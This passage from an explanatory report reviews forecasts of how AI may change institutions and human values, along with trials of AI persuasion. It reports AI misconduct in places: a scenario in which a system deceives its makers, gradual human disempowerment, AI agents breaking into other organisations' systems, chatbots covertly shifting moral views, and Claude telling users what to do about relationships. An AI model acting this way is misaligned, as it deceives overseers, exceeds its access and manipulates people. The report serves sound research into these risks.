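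Also in 2025, Tiancheng Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets into a test called SimBench, on which the best model scored about 41 out of 100. Training models to follow instructions made them better at questions on which most people agree and worse at questions that divide people. This is a serious drawback for studying values, since forecasters mostly want to know about the divisive questions. The same year, Joseph Suh and colleagues partly remedied this by training models directly on survey results, which cut the gap between simulated and real opinion by up to 46%. Scores on SimBench rose steadily with model size, so the much stronger models of late 2026 may do better.

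Other researchers simulate whole societies, in which artificial people talk, work and react to policies. These simulations could in principle show an institution changing as people adapt. In AgentSociety, a 2025 project at Tsinghua University, more than 10,000 simulated people had about five million interactions, and the researchers studied subjects such as polarization and a universal basic income. But Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed such simulations in 2025 and found that many researchers had judged them only by whether the behaviour looked believable. A simulation can pass that test by repeating familiar stories about how societies behave.

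All these tests compare a model with opinions people already hold. Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee came closer to prediction in 2023 by training a model on the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021. For years when the survey had left out a question, the model's estimates of national opinion correlated at 0.98 with the real figures. For questions it had never seen in any year, the correlation was 0.67. Filling a gap between two known years is much easier than forecasting, because the later figure shows where opinion was heading.

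Austin Kozlowski and colleagues ran a better test in 2024. They asked a model trained on text from before the pandemic to answer questions about COVID-19 as an American liberal or conservative. It got the direction of the difference between the two groups right 84% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was possible because the arguments over masks and vaccines drew on older disagreements about freedom, safety and trust in institutions. A model trained on past opinion can therefore sometimes show how people will apply their existing values to something new.

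Predicting changes in the values themselves is harder. A model that imitates the conservatives of 2019 will keep giving their answers, however far in the future the researcher sets the scene. A model told that the year is 2050 has to rely on what people have written about the future, including predictions like Seaborg's robot maid and Keynes's fifteen-hour week. Asking a model for a forecast may work better than asking it to play a respondent, since AI systems now forecast events in the coming months about as well as the best people do. But nobody knows whether that skill extends to values decades ahead.

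Researchers could test whether a language model can anticipate moral change by training one only on text written before 1991 and asking it what share of Americans would accept same-sex relations in 2018. They could compare its answer with the survey result and with the much lower figure expected from cohort replacement alone. A single success could be luck, so they would need to repeat the test on many attitudes, including some that hardly changed.

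## What current AI forecasts assume about society

An AI forecast can cover only the technology, or also who will use it, how laws and jobs will change, what people will come to value and whether anyone will try to stop it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, separates three stages that forecasters often confuse. First, a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Finally, AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

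The gaps between stages can be long. Although ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to become more productive across the sector. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. RAND's last stage is still mostly about economics and security, and a country could pass through it without changing its schools or its views on marriage.

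### Two dates 69 years apart

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of fully automating labour by 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

The 69-year gap is poor evidence of how slowly institutions adapt, because most of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

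These dates are now outdated, as are the older ones in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), where the median for an easier standard, doing most jobs as well as a typical person, was 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the newest figures from a large expert panel, based on a survey that closed in May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, an even chance of that happening by 2050. If one person gave both answers, their overall chance would be 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The panel used its own definition of AGI, so these figures don't necessarily mean that researchers have become more cautious since 2023.

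The panel may already have been too cautious. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

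The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much AI would matter to society by 2040. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter more. Those forecasts cover the size of the change but not what will change. A more specific question was whether AI would make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next twenty years. About two thirds of both the experts and the public expected people to get worse, compared with half of the superforecasters. Those answers would be hard to score in 2046, but they show that not all of these forecasters assume private life will stay the same.

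### A social assumption inside a technical forecast

Some forecasts openly leave society out. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, lists work, education, politics and culture among the things AGI could change. But it concentrates on computing and leaves forecasts about legal and regulatory limits to others.

They estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of it. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to 10, so a decade of such growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion. But the growth in spending depends on investors, voters and regulators. If spending stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the yearly factor would be 4.5 and the ten-year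 factor about 3.4 million, which is still enormous but about 3,000 times smaller.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story about a fictional company that automates its own research and builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. It assumes society changes as AI advances. In late 2026, AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. By mid-2027, a tenth of Americans consider an AI a close friend. In October, someone leaks evidence that the company's newest system is deceiving its makers, and the story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a small committee of executives and officials decides to slow down.

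The institutions that matter in "AI 2027" are mostly AI companies and the American and Chinese governments. Schools, courts and families barely appear. This is a reasonable simplification over two years because of cultural lag, the tendency of laws and customs to change more slowly than technology. If superhuman AI did arrive in 2027, the country would have mostly the same laws and customs as in 2025.

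Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to about 2030 by late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, moved it earlier again in November. All its authors now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They were persuaded mainly by METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

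Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that data from inside AI companies show AI handling much shorter tasks. The original *AI 2027* implied that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are more than 100 times as long as OpenAI and Google report from their own work. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since AI could speed up research a good deal by doing many short tasks. But Naam's figures are evidence against assuming that an AI that does well on tests can take over the work of an office.

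Lifland and his colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in giving their 2027 date, although they want one. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario showing how a slowdown might happen. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, but the group thinks a political decision could move the date by ten years.

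### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a sudden takeover or even a hostile AI. It starts with why institutions serve people. Employers need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture depends on people to make it and pass it on. These needs give ordinary people some leverage.

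If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't. A government that can tax AI companies depends less on taxing wages, so it has less reason to listen to wage earners, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their citizens. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which influences what they want from companies and governments. These changes reinforce one another. Elections, firms and newspapers may still exist, but they gradually stop responding to people.

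This is a forecast of second-order change because it follows from how companies, officials and audiences adapt. It also shows why counting surviving institutions can mislead. A forecaster could correctly predict that parliaments would still meet in 2060 but miss that they would no longer matter.

### The Age of Em

The economist Robin Hanson went furthest in working out what new institutions a single technology would lead to. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy, or "em", on a computer. He then uses standard economics and psychology to predict the society that would follow.

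Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future society of ems, which are computer emulations of human brains. Copying an em costs little more than the hardware it runs on, so employers can have as many workers as they like, and competition pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running one. Ems therefore work most of the time. Employers repeatedly copy the best person for each job, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Copies of the same person trust one another and form clans, which take over much of what families and firms do now. An em might copy itself for an afternoon's work, after which the copy would end, and this would require a different attitude to death. Hanson expects these hard-working, poor ems to hold values closer to those of farming societies than of today's rich countries.

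He could derive so much because an em has a human mind, which let him keep human nature fixed. He also assumed fairly weak regulation, although many people would probably want to ban the copying of minds. His conclusions, like Ogburn's about the tin can, depend on a long chain of steps. So far, AI has developed through systems that learn from data rather than copy anyone's brain. His account of clans depends on copied people, so it is of little use for understanding today's AI. His argument about wages requires only that a capable worker can be copied cheaply, so it might still apply.

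### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little until they redesigned the building and the work around many small motors, which took a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to need similar changes, and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

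"AI as Normal Technology" separates improvements in AI itself from the slower work of building products and changing organisations to suit them. It also warns that test scores can be a poor guide to usefulness, since a lawyer's job involves much more than answering the kind of questions found on a bar exam. The paper calls on governments to make society more resilient, so its forecast doesn't assume that institutions will cope without intervention.

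It is unclear whether slow organisations will survive. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise, but a new firm can build itself around AI from the start and take an old firm's customers. Sarma and colleagues also argue that very capable systems might solve their own deployment problems. Present data can't settle this, because we would expect small economic effects both if AI spreads slowly and in the early years of a technology that later transforms society.

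The forecasts differ most in their last three columns.

| Forecast | Capability | Deployment | Institutions | Values | Society's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | The main question | Seldom asked | Mostly left out | Mostly left out | Mostly left out |
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman within three years | Fast | Mainly AI companies and governments | Little change | Protests, then a political choice |
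| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Improves steadily | Wide, because of competition | Keep their form but stop needing people | Change as AI makes more of the culture | Loses force over time |
| *The Age of Em* | One breakthrough | Very fast | Almost all change | Closer to those of farmers | Mostly assumed away |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Improves quickly | Slow | Adapt over decades | Little discussed | Rules and resistance slow adoption |

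### Jedlička's critique

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He focuses on Kulveit's scenario and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up until society collapses. He argues that both extend present trends and take people's present attitudes as given. They include feedback that makes things worse, but none that works in the other direction, such as job losses leading to protests and then to a law that slows AI down. For this reason, Jedlička considers both scenarios technologically deterministic, even though they discuss politics and culture at length.

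He then describes several ways people could change the course of events, including through what they believe. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effect may be the same whether or not AI caused them.

People also organise against technology that threatens their work. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of AI.

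Institutions can send countries down different paths. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and such choices become hard to reverse once people have built around them. Early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models openly, may be just as hard to reverse. The European Union, China and the United States also have very different laws, which gives some reason to doubt that the whole world will slide into disempowerment together.

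His last mechanism is psychological. He cites an experiment in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak. Some people may come to prefer AI companions and defend them politically. Others may feel restricted by the same product, for example as an AI carer, and rebel, which psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička's most original idea is that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI exists. He defines a "social singularity" as a sudden social change caused by people expecting a technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI's progress becomes explosive. To qualify, the reaction must go beyond protest and redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. It might prevent the technological singularity altogether.

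He is right that these scenarios contain little organised resistance, and there are good historical reasons to expect some. But he gives no probabilities, and because he allows that an upheaval might stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen those already in power, almost any future would fit his account. He acknowledges that he hasn't explained how to write better scenarios, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

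### What Kulveit and colleagues could reply

Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that they did consider resistance and explained why it might fail. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers won limits on AI while studios still needed them to write. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated weapons wouldn't need them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and his colleagues expect an AI-enhanced security service to hold off a revolution, and treats this as a gap, but it is better understood as a brief part of their argument.

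If this reply is right, the disagreement is mostly about timing. People have a good chance of changing the outcome if they resist while companies and governments still depend on them, but not if the harm becomes obvious only after that dependence has ended. The Luddites had some leverage and still lost, after Parliament made breaking machines punishable by death.

Differences between countries don't clearly support Jedlička's argument either. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and then come under pressure to drop its restrictions. Kulveit's argument depends on this kind of competition.

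Kulveit and colleagues presented disempowerment as the natural result of current trends and incentives. That is a forecast of how people will behave by default, so it has to account for any resistance they would put up. Kulveit and colleagues could also defend the scenario as a warning and point out that they proposed ways to preserve human influence, but that would be only a partial defence.

### Reactions in late 2026

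Events in 2026 offer an early test of Jedlička's idea, although people were demanding limits on future AI before then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of future machines that might outsmart and replace people. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading companies kept training more powerful models.

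People inside the industry are also reacting to expectations about AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. The signatories said companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

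Public opinion is harder to interpret. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The range partly reflects different wording. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In September, protesters demonstrated outside OpenAI's developer conference. In the preceding months, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, after which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Some of the alarm is therefore a response to what AI has already done, and the polls can't separate that from fear of what it might do next.

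The cause of the recent fall in American computer science enrolment is even less certain. Students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in about 2030, so their choice of subject depends on a forecast. The fall could be a case of people changing their lives because of AI they expect.

But the enrolment figures don't include students' reasons for choosing other subjects. Entry-level programming jobs were already scarce, and employers may have cut them because of AI, high interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic. Enrolment also fell steeply after the dot-com crash of 2000, when AI wasn't seen as a threat to programming jobs. Many graduate students in computing come from abroad, so visa rules may also affect their numbers. Researchers could learn more by asking applicants for their reasons, and by comparing computing with fields where jobs are scarce but few people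 expect AI to take over.

By Jedlička's definition, the social singularity hasn't happened. Companies are still building more advanced models, and Hendrix reports that the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. President Trump's reason, "whoever wins AI, wins," was also an expectation about AI. The belief that advanced AI is close attracts money and government support as well as opposition. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, which chip companies came to treat as a timetable they had to keep. Jedlička mentions that expectations can speed AI up, but he mostly emphasizes conflict and resistance.

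Forecasters have little experience of predicting these reactions. The AI Futures Project and others ran a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project reports that the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found that entrants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. One year of results can't show a general bias, and public concern may have caught up with the forecast since.

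Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different policies. That would help with a forecast like the one Lifland and his colleagues made in November, which applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down. If Congress passed a ban and the system they forecast did not appear in 2027, anyone who remembered only the date would wrongly think the forecast had failed.

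## Experiments and field studies of AI changing people's views

AI can change people's views by talking to them or by changing their circumstances. For example, a chatbot might persuade someone to support a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, while a programmer who loses a job to AI might come to support it without discussing it with a chatbot. Researchers have run many trials of chatbot persuasion, but they know much less about what happens to people's values when AI changes their work, income or relationships. Forecasts of second-order change depend mostly on those changes in circumstances.

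### Five minutes on a moral question

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of about 23, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating the acts, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes.

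For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the act again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them did so again about two weeks later.

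| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved by 1.25 points towards strictness and by 0.5 towards leniency, and neither shift had faded after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the effects grew over that time, but the later changes were small enough to be due to chance.

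The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, which makes the results harder to interpret. Extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people answer again, even without any argument. The average change in the neutral chats would not show this, because falls in high ratings would cancel out rises in low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But thinking about an act for five minutes might also make people more moderate, and participants who chatted about pets did not do that. Having the chatbot sometimes argue for a more extreme rating would help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of reflection.

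The study also measured something narrower than values, because participants rated only the eight original acts. Someone who becomes stricter about a manager promoting a relative may not become stricter about a politician who does the same. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed inconsistently. Some participants may have remembered their last rating and repeated it. After the researchers removed two outliers, the overall difference between the persuasive and neutral chats was only just significant at two weeks (p = 0.043).

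Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the chatbot's aim, because participants found both kinds of chat equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since a person can like a chatbot and still know that it is arguing a case. The trial gives good reason to think that a chatbot can shift a moral judgement for at least two weeks, but researchers need to repeat it with far more people and with acts that participants haven't discussed.

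### AI against expert persuaders

The largest of these trials, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. In three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a non-political subject.

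AI shifted opinion by about 14 points. Members of the public shifted it by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, even though the debaters had chosen the policies and prepared for about eight hours. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase could be due to chance.

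The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

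In a fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants for their views again. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policies five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

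A shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation. Nobody knows whether more conversations would add to it. In a real campaign, people would also hear from the other side, which could use AI too, so some of the effects might cancel out.

### Influence people didn't ask for

An early experiment suggested that AI could also influence people who only wanted help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, a language model the researchers had instructed to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Most users thought the suggestions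 were balanced. The researchers didn't check whether the shift lasted.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

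Participants in these experiments had to write about the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

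Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers calculated that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert argument would have moved the result by 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that many people never received the covert message. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation. Even so, 40% had not seen a mention by the end.

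Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and open persuasion. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. If the covert argument affected only people who received it, dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect on them of about 0.07, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert messages were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

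Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than others to say it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried to make the argument stronger would probably lose more users.

### Why the trials seem to disagree

The trials used different scales, but dividing each shift by the full range of its scale gives a rough comparison.

| Trial | Exposure to the topic | Shift at first measurement | Later shift |
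|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, stricter | 5 minutes | 16% | 19% after two weeks |
| Teng and colleagues, more lenient | 5 minutes | 6% | 8% after two weeks |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | About 14 minutes | 13% | 2% after five to ten months |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One conversation | 12% | Not measured |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Occasional mentions over eight weeks | 1% | Not measured |

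Secrecy is probably not the main reason the covert argument about basic income did so little, because the chatbot in Hong Kong hid its aim too. Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It described social media more favourably to some of them than to the rest, who heard both pros and cons. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income. Hidden bias can therefore change opinions when people spend a whole conversation on the subject.

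Outside experiments, people seldom discuss politics with chatbots. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the researchers' platform and immigration in 0.3%. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterms, concerned elections or voting. But a company that wanted to influence how its users raise their children or treat their partners might not need them to bring up politics, since people already ask chatbots about those things.

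Timing also affects the comparison. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have read the last argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. These people may have differed from other participants in other ways, so this result can't show how fast the effect faded. The side experiment on social media is better evidence of fading. Its effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks.

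The Hong Kong and British results are compatible. Teng and colleagues stopped measuring after about two weeks, and a shift that lasted that long could still be mostly gone after ten months.

The trials can't show that moral judgements are at least as easy to change as policy opinions, because the researchers chose subjects on which they expected people to be open to persuasion. Teng and colleagues picked acts that a pilot group had rated near the middle of the scale, and Velez and colleagues picked basic income because few Americans have firm views on it. Neither team tried to change anyone's mind about abortion or the existence of God. Kiley and Vaisey found that on most survey questions, few American adults lastingly changed their answers over four years of interviews, though they must have heard plenty of arguments in that time.

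### Changes in how people speak and write

Observing people who already use AI avoids the artificial setting of a trial but makes causes harder to identify. The most convincing evidence concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used certain words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more often than people did. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines the use of these words in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, which run to April 2026 in the latest version of the study.

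The researchers built a comparison for each word from other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison within 18 months. It rose by only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects.

Speakers might have used more of ChatGPT's favoured words because they were reading from notes that AI had written, or because those words were already becoming fashionable. The researchers tried to exclude scripted speech with a classifier that was right about 90% of the time. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no comparable rise. In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they described new pictures a few minutes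 later, they used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary.

Evidence from a smaller collection of podcasts is more mixed. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared how often 20 words associated with AI were used before and after 2022, and found that 14 became more common and six less common. Use of "crucial" fell by about a quarter. Anderson and colleagues didn't estimate how usage would have changed without ChatGPT, so ordinary shifts in fashion could explain some of the changes.

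Written language has changed more than speech because writers can paste in text that AI wrote. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that researchers processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 with a language model. A scientist who pastes a paragraph from ChatGPT into a paper hasn't necessarily changed how they think or speak.

"Delve" later fell below its comparison level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts. By then, newer versions of ChatGPT were using it less and many people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid it. If so, people reacted against AI's influence once they noticed it, and a forecaster who extended the trend in early 2024 would have been wrong within a year or so. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common. These changes in word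 use don't show that anyone's values changed, since people can adopt a word without changing what they care about.

### Asking AI what to do

Advice on personal decisions bears more directly on people's values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% said they never did. But these participants used chatbots unusually often, with 87% using them for some purpose at least a few times a week.

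In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of users handing over their moral judgement. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems.

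In some of these conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. A few users later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a conversation distorting someone's moral judgement, though this would be hard to detect from a transcript.

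Among conversations that users chose to rate, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. People may have begun to rely more on AI, or the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

The records also don't show what users would have done otherwise. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a husband might once have asked a sister, a priest or an advice columnist, any of whom could have pressed their own view harder. Users rated risky conversations more favourably than average. They may have enjoyed being flattered, or wanted someone else to decide.

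### Companionship and time with other people

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Those who kept using it for companionship tended to have less contact with other people and lower well-being. But people may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely or losing friends, which could also explain this pattern. The sample also shrank from 1,182 people to 439, and those who stayed may have been unusually attached to the service or unusually unhappy.

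A randomized trial avoids much of this problem. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the effect of giving up AI for two weeks among 625 Americans who used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day. Giving it up made people less lonely and increased their contact with others. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The effect probably arose because people who couldn't ask ChatGPT sometimes asked a colleague or friend instead.

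Participants knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected to. They had also agreed to stop for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who couldn't do without it. Two weeks is also too short to show whether people would keep up the extra contact. Still, this study is the best evidence here that AI can affect people's relationships without trying to persuade them.

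### When circumstances change

The deactivation trial measured loneliness and contact but didn't test whether people came to value friendship differently. Someone who sees less of their friends might miss them and value friendship more, or get used to being alone and value it less. A forecaster would need to know which response is more common, and how that response affects marriage or the number of children people have.

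Chatbots can also change people's circumstances through the advice they give. If a chatbot persuades someone to leave a marriage, they will still be divorced after the effect of the conversation has faded, which may take only months. Living through the years that follow may then change their views on marriage. A trial that measured only their opinion of marriage after ten months might find no effect.

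Sharma and colleagues consider what might happen if people who work with AI outcompete those who work without it. If the AI's suggestions influence what those people produce, an office's work could come to reflect different values even though nobody there has changed their mind. Newcomers might then learn to treat those values as a normal part of the job.

Researchers can sometimes randomize a change in circumstances. OpenResearch, a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has studied the effects of a guaranteed income as a possible response to unemployment caused by AI. A similar trial could ask participants over several years how much they value work, leisure and independence. Taking people's jobs away at random would be unethical, but researchers could follow workers whose employers adopt AI at different times.

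Such a study would still compare people who lost their jobs with others who kept theirs. Someone who is out of work while the neighbours go to the office may feel ashamed and keep believing that a respectable adult has a job. If most of the neighbours also lost their jobs that year, that person might start to doubt it.

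## Mathematical models of values and AI changing together

Trials of chatbots have followed people for months at most, and have mostly measured how chatbots influence people. But AI systems also learn from the people who use them. A mathematical model can represent influence in both directions over any period, though the modeller has to assume how each side responds. Recent models give quite different results for how this mutual influence affects people's values.

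### An assistant that remembers old values

Suppose a man believes that a respectable adult has a full-time job. AI then takes over much of the paid work in his town, and he slowly adopts a view of work that better suits the new conditions. But his AI assistant has learned from years of conversations that he cares about full-time work, so it keeps steering him towards job advertisements.

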